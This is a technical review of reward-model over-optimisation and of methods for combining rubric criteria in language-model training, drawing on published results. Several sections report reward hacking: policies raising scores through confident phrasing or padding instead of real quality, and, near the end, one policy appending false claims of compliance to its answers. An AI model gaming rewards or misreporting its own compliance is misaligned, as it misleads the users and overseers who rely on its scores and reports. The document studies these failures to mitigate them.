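Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Measuring it with human raters is expensive because they have to rate new responses at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised responses against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

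One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gain in gold score followed

gain = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with b log d in place of bd. In their experiments a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

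More preference data delays the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K passes about log M, more divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Each extra unit of K therefore needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

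Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), and grew far more slowly than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. According to the formula, that 500-fold increase in data raises the peak gain by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged policy, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

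Their model also assumes that the quality of each response is unrelated to the quality of any other, so a comparison gives information only about the responses compared. When the score is a weighted sum of three criteria, every comparison helps to estimate the same three weights. A shortage of data is then likely to matter less than what the three criteria leave out.

### When the score omits something people value

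Correct weights aren't enough if the score leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several valued attributes, in which an agent optimises a score that covers only some of those attributes.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, but because attention is limited, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers' score includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that the feed starts out diverse and good for its community, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

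| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The weights on revenue and engagement quality are right throughout, because each attribute counts once in both the score and the true value. At the start, cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees enough attention to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. After the midpoint, giving up a unit of diversity adds less than one unit of revenue, but the score keeps rising because it doesn't include diversity.

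Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising such a score without limit eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. The result holds for any continuous score that rises with each attribute it includes, under two main assumptions. The first is that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is closed and bounded.) The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The feed in the table violates the second assumption, so its value stops falling at 14.1.

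They also show that changing the score during optimisation can help. The designers should include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and replace them when others overtake them. In the table, those attributes are revenue and engagement quality up to the midpoint, where all four attributes are equally worth improving and further gains are no longer guaranteed. This method requires designers who know what people currently value most, an optimiser that doesn't waste resources, and updates made before the policy has moved far.

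The theorem applies only loosely to chat assistants, because a clearer answer need not be less accurate and developers stop training long before the limit. But researchers have seen the same pattern when training on rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a sum of rubric criteria for medical consultations raised coverage by five points. Appropriateness, measured on criteria kept out of training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. When two language models judged the answers without a rubric, one preferred the model from before this training in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other preferred it in nearly all.

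A stronger judge doesn't solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a medical model trained with a strong judge. Three leading language models preferred the trained model to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper attributes such reversals to qualities missing from the rubric, including factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

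Qualities the rubric includes can also get worse. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, grouped rubric criteria into broader dimensions and found that some dimensions' scores fell steadily as the total rose. The policy favoured dimensions covered by many criteria. A weighted sum allows such trade-offs by design, so a falling dimension is a fault only if users would reject the trade-off.

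### Errors among the best-scoring responses

Training favours responses near the top of the score, so errors there do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the effect exactly for a simple case. They rank the starting model's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and assume that the reward model uses the same scale but may put responses in the wrong places. If t(u) is the true rank of a response that the reward model places at u, the average true rank after training is

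∫ t(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the result equals the trained model's win rate against the starting model. With β at 0.1, a response at the very top counts about 150 times as much as one in the middle.

The table applies this formula to a perfect reward model and to two that put half of the responses in exactly the wrong order.

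| β | Perfect | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Misordering the worst half of the responses has almost no effect on the win rate once the optimisation pressure is high. Misordering the best half seems tolerable under light pressure, but as the pressure increases, the win rate peaks and then falls almost to chance, much as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The KL divergence is the same for all three reward models at each β, so it can't be used to detect this fall. The calculation assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a reward that favours the friendlier of two equally good answers.

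Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained policies on rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then revised it to distinguish between pairs of excellent answers. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2% of pairs of weak responses but only 40.3% of pairs of strong ones, counting ties as errors. Revising the rubrics using four varied pairs raised agreement to 69.8% on weak pairs and 47.9% on strong ones.

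In health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the revised rubrics declined only much later. On medical prompts, the win rate against a stronger model was 34.4% with the revised rubrics and 21.7% with the initial ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts. Only about 9% of the changes to the medical rubrics were to scoring weights or scales, so better criteria probably account for most of the gain.

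Weights fitted to a product's logs also stop being right as the score is pushed harder. An ordinary regression counts every logged response equally, but training depends mainly on responses better than nearly all of those in the log.

### Refitting to selected responses

Refitting the weights to the trained policy's own responses puts the data where training needs them. These responses have unusually high criterion scores, because training selected for them, but that alone does not bias the weights. If the outcome really is a weighted sum of the scores plus unrelated noise, the same relationship holds among high-scoring responses as among all the others. (Selecting by outcome, for instance by keeping only responses with a thumbs-up, would bias the weights.)

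Selection does make the weights less precise. Suppose two criterion scores are independent and standard normal, and only the top tenth of responses by their sum remain. After dividing the sum by its standard deviation, the cutoff is z = 1.28 and the average above it is λ = 1.755. The remaining variance is

1 + zλ − λ² = 0.17

so the standard error in the direction of the sum is 1/√0.17 = 2.4 times larger for the same number of responses. Restoring the original precision takes about six times as many.

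Among the selected responses, the two scores have a correlation of −0.71, because a response that is weak on one criterion must be strong on the other to be included. The difference between the scores varies as much as it did before selection, so the data still show clearly whether one criterion matters more than the other, but they show less clearly how much the two matter together. The standard error of each weight grows by a factor of 1.9.

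If the true relationship is curved, selecting answers for high scores changes the fitted weights. Suppose friendliness, scored from 0 to 10, adds 1.2f − 0.1f² to users' satisfaction, which rises until f = 6 and then falls. A straight line fitted to answers with friendliness around 3 has a slope of 0.6, while one fitted around 8 has a slope of −0.4. A policy trained on the first weight will raise friendliness past 6, and a refit will then give friendliness a negative weight.

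Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute over-optimisation to the change in the policy's responses during training. If a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, its best-fitting parameters depend on which responses it has to judge. Even unlimited data from the starting policy would then give the wrong parameters for the trained policy. They demonstrate this in a toy task with a very small reward model, whose accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. Refitting the reward model made it accurate enough on responses close to the new policy's for training to continue.

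The method needs no new labels. It reuses the old comparisons and counts a comparison more heavily when the new policy is more likely to write its responses. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% after two refits.

The refits may explain only part of this gain, because Ackermann and colleagues also reset the starting point of the KL penalty at each stage. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. One refit brought it to 68.6%, and another to 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also raised each comparison's weight to the power 0.001. A comparison that had become a million times more likely would then count at most 1.4% more, so each refit used nearly the same data as the original fit.

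### When the policy learns to game a score

Gaming can move the weights even when the true relationship is a straight line. Let a criterion score be m = q + g, where q is real quality and g is anything that raises the score without improving the response, such as confident phrasing. Suppose q has a variance of 1 and g is independent of it. The refitted weight is

cov(outcome, m) / var(m)

If users are not fooled, the outcome depends only on q and the weight is 1/(1 + var(g)). If users value g as much as q, the outcome depends on m and the weight is always 1.

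| var(g) | Users not fooled | Users value g half as much as q | Users value g as much as q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 |

Random error in a criterion score shrinks its weight in the same way, but a policy can learn to produce more g. If users see through the gaming, refitting lowers the weight and the policy gains less from gaming, but if they value g as much as q, refitting gives the old weight again, however much gaming there is. Refitting therefore corrects only errors that affect the measured outcome. Outcomes measured later, such as whether advice worked or code was kept, may depend less on g.

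Refitting the weights can also miss gaming that users do see through. If a stock compliment adds two points to every response's score, g doesn't vary and the weight stays at 1. Only the regression's constant changes, falling by two, so developers need to monitor it as well.

The ratio also assumes that q and g are independent. Gao and colleagues derive the same ratio for random errors in a reward model, and note that it cannot explain why gold scores eventually fall. If q and g are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher quality on average, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests. Quality can fall if gaming replaces real work, for instance when a policy pads an answer instead of checking it. With var(g) at 3, a correlation of −0.58 between q and g is enough to reduce the refitted weight to zero.

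### Does repeated refitting settle down?

Each refit changes the reward, which in turn changes the policy and the data for the next refit. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study such loops in general in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are at high risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. The paper calls a model stable if refitting it to the data that result from its use gives the same model.

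The gaming example can show how a loop behaves. Suppose users are not fooled and var(g) = kw², where w is the weight used in the last round of training and k measures how readily the policy games the score. The next refit then gives

new weight = 1 / (1 + kw²)

With k at 1 and a starting weight of 1, successive refits give 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight settles at 0.68. With k at 10, they give 0.09, 0.92, 0.10 and 0.90, and the weight eventually alternates between 0.89 and 0.11. A high weight fills the data with gaming, so the next refit cuts it sharply. The low weight removes the reason to game, so the score looks trustworthy again and the next refit raises the weight. Refitting settles only if k is below 4. With k at 10, moving only halfway to the new weight each time would make the weight settle at 0.39.

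Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if

εL/γ < 1

ε is how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, L is how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten refits cut the distance to about a thousandth of its original size or less. If any condition on the data or the loss fails, refitting may never converge.

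Plain least squares with several criteria doesn't meet the theorem's curvature condition, because a single response gives no information about weight changes that leave its total score the same. Adding a ridge penalty fixes this. The theorem also assumes that the same parameters always produce the same data. That is roughly true if developers restart training from the same model after each refit, but if they continue from the latest policy, its responses also depend on earlier rewards.

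A stable point need not be the best one, even for prediction. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and its prediction influences the coin, which lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. Refitting settles at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.188. At θ = 0.33 the model predicts 83% and heads comes up only 77% of the time, but the error is lower, at 0.183, because the higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coin therefore more predictable. Refitting from there would move θ back toward 0.25 and raise the error.

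Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model must be close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can otherwise be far from the best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

Even the best point in this theory only minimizes prediction error. When users value gaming as much as quality, a weight of 1 is stable from the first refit and predicts their reactions perfectly, but the policy can then earn all its reward from g.

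### Evidence from language-model training

No published study appears to have refitted the weights of named criteria at successive stages of a language model's training and reported how they changed. Rieser and Lemon's refits for their music player used a similar method, but on a much simpler system.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the whole reward model and trained a policy against it. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In the first round the gold model's score turned negative at high KL divergence, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

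Keeping the preferences from every round worked better than using only the newest. Restarting each policy from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised.

These experiments test refitting under favourable conditions. The gold model both labelled the data and graded the result, so every error that counted against the grade also showed up in the labels. This corresponds to users who are not fooled. Ackermann and colleagues' main experiments have the same limitation, and neither study shows what happens when the people supplying the labels make the same mistakes as the reward.

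A reward can stay about as accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. Over 100 training steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. But the run was short, and the reward measured only correctness on questions with an answer key. A sum that also includes tone and clarity gives the policy more ways to raise its score.

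A company with its own logs could measure weight drift directly. It would score responses from several versions of its assistant with the same judge, refit the weights for each version on the same number of responses, and compare the changes in the weights with their standard errors. It would also need to keep serving an old version to some users. If that version's weights also changed, users' tastes had probably changed, as Walker expected in 2000, and training would not be the only cause of the drift.

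## Which ways of combining criteria hold up better under optimisation?

A weighted sum gives the same reward for every extra point on a criterion, however high the score already is, and refitting the weights doesn't change that. A policy can therefore keep raising whichever score is easiest and neglect the others. The alternatives limit how much one criterion can contribute, make its credit depend on other criteria, or shift weight between criteria during training.

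### Diminishing returns

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding it. For each prompt and criterion they choose a reference score that counts as good enough. Their criterion scores come from Bradley-Terry models, so the gap between a response's score r and the reference gives the chance σ(r − reference) that a person would prefer the response to one at the reference level. Here σ is the S-shaped Bradley-Terry function. The composite score is

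R = log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂) + …

R is a sum of log probabilities, so it equals the logarithm of their product. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good on every criterion.

The table applies this to three answers to the rice question, with scores measured from the reference.

| | Correctness | Friendliness | Plain sum | Chance good on correctness | Chance good on friendliness | Chance good on both | Transformed sum |
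|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 90% | 90% | 81% | −0.21 |
| Warm, doubtful | −0.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 45% | 99% | 45% | −0.81 |
| Very warm, doubtful | −0.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 45% | 99.9% | 45% | −0.80 |

The first two answers tie under the plain sum, and the very warm one wins easily. But the balanced answer wins under the transformed sum, and extra warmth can't change that, because the chance of being good on both criteria can't exceed the 45% chance of being good on correctness.

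Each transformed score has a slope equal to one minus the chance of being good. This slope acts as an effective weight, which shrinks as the score rises. For the friendly answer of doubtful correctness, the weight is 0.55 on correctness and 0.01 on friendliness. When two scores are both far below the reference, their slopes are close to 1, so they still trade off almost one for one.

Like clipping, the transformation reduces the influence of very high scores, which reward models are unlikely to rank reliably. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β at 1, training favours the second answer by a factor of ten if it uses raw scores, but only 1.01 if it uses transformed scores.

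Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model to be helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum succeeded more often at every level of KL divergence, and the gap was widest at high divergence, where the weighted sum's results deteriorated. The transformed sum also did better in best-of-n sampling, where the policy doesn't change, so some of the benefit comes from picking more balanced responses. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to check, so it would tend to miss any errors they shared.

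Developers still decide how much each criterion matters, but they do it by setting references. If the reference for friendliness is low, the policy soon has little more to gain from being friendly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of zero did worse than raw scores, so the method needs sensible references. The assumption that criteria are independent can also fail. If "is clear" and "is easy to follow" each have a 50% chance of being met and nearly always agree, the chance of meeting both is close to 50%, but the formula gives 25%. Near-duplicates therefore count twice, as they do in a plain sum.

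### Limits on each score

A developer can also give each criterion a target score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for the score at which quality stops rising, which they call the proxy point. They train the policy to reach that score but not exceed it, and aim for the policy closest to the starting model among those that hit every target.

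The weights come from a standard technique for constrained problems. Each criterion has a multiplier μ, which serves as its weight, and after each round of training

new μ = old μ + η × (target − average score)

where η is a step size. In the earlier example, satisfaction was 1.2f − 0.1f² and peaked at a friendliness f of 6, so the target is 6. With η at 0.1, an average friendliness of 3 raises the weight by 0.3, and an average of 7 lowers it by 0.1. The weight settles once the average stays at 6. If it can go below zero, the policy loses reward for overshooting. If it stops at zero, friendliness merely stops earning reward, and it may keep rising because it goes along with something else.

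Moskovitz and colleagues tested both versions by training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how much the wording overlapped with a real reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other text metrics as a stand-in for quality. When they trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. The proxy points, where quality peaked, shifted when they considered both scores together, because the scores were correlated. Targets found jointly worked better than targets found separately.

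Both constrained versions beat a weighted sum that used the best weights from ten trial runs. The version with negative weights did slightly better than the other, because the other's intent score rose past its target. The negative-weight version was also more stable than the weighted sum when training ran three times as long. The targets needed to be fairly accurate. Quality levelled off early when they were 10% too low, and over-optimisation returned when they were 10% too high.

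The main drawback is that someone must measure true quality to find the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model based on a language model and used a gold model to find the target. Moskovitz and colleagues could find targets within a single run by checking quality periodically, but they note that in their small problem the search may have started near a good answer. They also used the same quality measure to choose the targets and to report the results, so that measure was no longer an independent test.

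A target for average friendliness also does little to constrain individual responses. If half of a policy's answers score 2 for friendliness and half score 10, the average is 6, but satisfaction averages 2.0, compared with 3.6 if every answer scored 6.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

Some criteria only make sense if another is met. Earlier, a tool-using model received a bonus for grounding its answer in evidence even when the answer was wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address this problem with GEAR, a method that reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite has probably failed. A language model reads each rubric before training and marks which criteria depend on which. During training,

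adjusted score = judge's score × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. With several prerequisites, the method multiplies by one such bracket for each. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for an activation condition, which determines whether a criterion applies at all. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

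Suppose a judge gives an answer 0.9 for "cites a food-safety source", and this depends on "gives the right number of days".

| Relation | Credit if q = 0.9 | Credit if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in a plain sum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Activation condition | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs for each method. The table gives average scores on the three benchmarks.

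| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating: no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Plain sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria achieved more than half of GEAR's gain, and any developer can do that without changing how the scores are combined. The dependencies also have to be real, since randomly rewired ones scored slightly below the plain sum on the medical benchmark. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's response in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

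GEAR also withholds a lot of deserved credit. When the judge considered both a criterion and one of its prerequisites met, GEAR kept on average only 27% of the criterion's score, though other failed prerequisites may account for part of the loss. On cases that people had labelled, it kept 65%, compared with 23% for hard gating. An error about a prerequisite also affects the score for criteria that depend on it. In the example, if the judge wrongly marks the number of days as incorrect, the answer also loses most of its credit for the source. Lv and colleagues checked 180 dependencies by hand and found 92% valid, but they didn't measure how many the language model had missed.

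Other strict rules have done badly with language-model judges. *Focal Reward* tested a veto, which applies hard rules before counting the other scores, and a rule that emphasises each response's worst score. Both averaged 2.9 to 5.1 points below the best weighted sum on all three models.

### Strict priorities

Strict ordering may work better when a program can check the most important criterion. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, rank criteria so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. They first train specialist models, such as one for correct reasoning and one for brevity. The model they want to improve then writes solutions to maths problems, and the method checks each solution against the criteria in order. The first criterion it fails determines which specialist teaches the model how to continue the solution.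 If a specialist's corrections conflict with those of a higher-ranked one, the method removes the conflicting part. A solution that passes every criterion leads to no change.

The starting model, with about 30 billion parameters, solved 71.1% of the competition problems. Training it on an equally weighted combination of correctness, reasoning quality and brevity shortened its solutions from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 but lowered its accuracy to 55.9%. With correctness weighted 25 times as heavily as each of the other criteria, accuracy was still only 70.0%. The ranked method reached 74.5%, matching the best specialist, and achieved 47% of the brevity specialist's improvement.

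A much simpler rule, which gave wrong answers no credit for reasoning quality or brevity, also avoided the collapse. It retained 70% of the specialist's accuracy gain, compared with 103% for the ranked method. Each figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The ranked method also needs a trained specialist for each group of criteria.

Criteria near the bottom of the ranking can get little training. Suppose half of the solutions that reach each test fail it. With four tests after correctness, only one correct solution in 16 would be used to teach the last criterion. In the experiment with five ranked criteria, the model kept about 90% of the specialists' gains on the top two, but its scores for verification and efficiency ended slightly below where they started. Jang and colleagues accept this as a consequence of the ranking. It would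 be a poor trade-off for a product whose users would accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for answers half as long.

### When one score rises and another falls

The collapse in accuracy under equal weights is an example of what Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call cross-objective interference. They derive a simple approximation for one small training step:

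change in a criterion's average score ≈ step size × its covariance with the composite score

where the covariance is taken over the policy's current responses to each prompt. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 0.5, their variances are 0.05 and 0.20, and their covariance is −0.06. The covariance of accuracy with the composite score is 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.06 = −0.005, so accuracy falls. For brevity it is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07, so brevity rises, and so does the composite score. A weight of 0.6 on accuracy would be enough to make both rise. These covariances change as the policy does, so a weight that is safe early in training may not be safe later.

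Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining objectives and one of their own. The existing ones included weighted sums, a constrained method with self-adjusting multipliers, and several methods that combine the training gradients instead of the scores. Of 30 runs on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity, 19 showed interference, and accuracy suffered each time. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of two small Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three scores, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

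Training on accuracy alone gave one of the Qwen2.5 models a final accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 35.9% under an equally weighted sum. In a coding task, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed the tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and became more faithful to the source, presumably because they contained very little information.

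The approximation does not explain all of this. Maths accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the composite score was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the approximation covering only one step.

The COVER method raises a criterion's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. At the best target, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. But accuracy's covariance never reached that target, so its weight kept rising until it made up 74% of the total. A larger fixed weight on accuracy might have had much the same effect. COVER also didn't prevent the collapse of the summaries.

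### Moving weight during training

COVER never lowers a weight after raising it, so it can change the goal of training as well as the emphasis. Three other methods from 2026 are designed to change only the emphasis, by moving weight towards criteria on which the policy can still improve. Developers need to judge the finished model by the original priorities to tell whether these methods succeed.

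Training compares responses to the same prompt. If all the responses pass a criterion, or all fail it, the criterion adds the same amount to every total and the policy learns nothing from it. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained policy's responses all passed or all failed about half of the criteria in their medical and image-question rubrics, including about half of those with the highest weights.

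POW3R multiplies each human-set weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. A criterion gets a larger factor if its verdicts vary more across 16 responses than those on other criteria in the same category. For example, three criteria in one category might have equal weights and be passed by 16, eight and two of the responses. The standard deviations of their verdicts would be 0, 0.50 and 0.33. If these pass rates persisted, the factors would approach 0.67, 1.39 and 1.09, and the criteria's shares of the category's weight would move from a third each to 21%, 44% and 35%.

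The training algorithm subtracts the average total for the 16 responses and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the varying criteria by the same number would make no difference. But each category has a fixed share of the reward, so moving weight from the saturated criterion to the other two makes them count for more relative to criteria in other categories.

The human weights also still constrain the method, because the factors are limited. A criterion with a weight of 2 can never overtake one with a weight of 5 (at most 3.0 against at least 3.35), but one with a weight of 3 can.

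Tyagi and colleagues scored the finished policies with a stronger judge than they used in training. They applied the original weights, except on medical questions, where they used the benchmark's official scoring. POW3R beat a plain weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points in all six combinations of model and dataset. Nearly half of that gain came from giving every category equal weight, which needs no adjustment during training. On one model, POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In a separate test reported in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, POW3R beat ordinary training by 0.9 points.

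*Focal Reward* changes the weights much more. For each prompt, it estimates how fully the policy's better responses satisfy each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each starting weight by the square of 1 minus that estimate, then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. Suppose the answers to the rice question score 0.9 for correctness, 0.7 for clarity and 0.4 for friendliness.

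| | Starting weight | Squared gap | New weight | New weight if correctness drops to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Clarity | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Friendliness | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The accurate, brusque answer A scored slightly higher than the vague, friendly answer B under the starting weights. With the new weights, B leads by 8.4 to 3.9, and training pushes the policy towards it. The last column shows that correctness regains its weight only after the policy has become less accurate.

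The paper tests its models on six outside benchmarks, so the shifting weights don't affect the final scores. It reports that the better of two versions of Focal Reward, chosen separately for each comparison, beat the strongest fixed weighted sum in all 18 comparisons. When each version was compared with a fixed sum that had the same starting weights, Focal Reward won 35 of 36 comparisons. The average gains over the strongest fixed sum were between 1.4 and 2.5 points.

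*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) adjusts weights between stages of training. It groups criteria by severity, from "nice to have" to dangerous errors, and by whether altering a fact in the prompt changes the requirement. A group gains weight if the policy fails it more often than average. The method limits each adjustment and keeps larger weights on more severe criteria, so a frequently missed extra can't outweigh a medical necessity. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, was 6 to 20 points higher than with ordinary rubric training, and scores on HealthBench's hard questions rose by about 3 points. MetaRubric also changes the judging, rewrites unclear criteria and adds a reward for conveying specific facts, so these gains can't be attributed to the new weights alone.

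### Can reweighting amplify a judge's mistakes?

POW3R gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary, even if they vary because the judge is guessing. In the example above, the criterion that half the responses passed got the largest factor, and it would have got the same factor if the judge had been guessing. The cap of 1.5 limits how much extra weight such a criterion can get. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that any consistent bias in the judge's verdicts will also affect how the weight is distributed.

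Focal Reward and MetaRubric have a different weakness, in that a biased judge can distort their weights. If the judge is too harsh on a criterion, the policy appears to keep failing it, so its weight stays high or grows. A lenient judge makes the policy appear to have mastered the criterion, which then loses weight just when the policy most needs to improve on it.

Fan and Yoon tested how often judges give credit for content that is missing. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had marked correct on some criterion and had another model delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, the rubric required the assistant to ask where a patient lived, but the judge passed a response that only mentioned that guidelines vary by region. When they trained a model with these judges, its reward rose while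 a panel of three stronger judges gave it lower scores. MetaRubric therefore limits credit to the lowest of three judgements, which assess whether the response meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it.

Policies can learn to produce text that makes this kind of mistake more likely. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a policy trained with one rubric-based reward ended 133 responses on an instruction-following test with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 for the starting model. In 56 of these endings, it claimed to have complied. It failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. A policy trained with a different rubric-based reward claimed compliance in this way only once.

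A developer who wants to shift weight between criteria during training should first check the judge on the criteria that would gain or lose the most. The deletion test is a way to do this without expert labels. Tight limits on the factors also help, since none of these methods can distinguish a criterion that is hard for the policy to meet from one that the judge scores inaccurately.

### Checks outside the composite score

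All of these methods rely on the criteria developers have chosen, so none can protect a quality those criteria leave out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

Refitting the weights to fresh outcome data from the current policy helps, but it can't correct errors that the outcome doesn't reveal, so a company should also keep at least one outcome measure out of training. If it trains on thumbs-up clicks, for instance, it could have experts check a random sample of answers for accuracy at each stage, and stop or return to an earlier version when the composite score rises but accuracy falls. The company must not use the held-out measure to choose weights or targets, or that measure will gradually become part of what it is optimising.

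Some requirements should also have their own release limits, which gains on other criteria cannot offset. OpenAI had no such limit for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. It is useful to decide in advance what would block a release, such as dangerous errors in more than 1% of answers about medicines.

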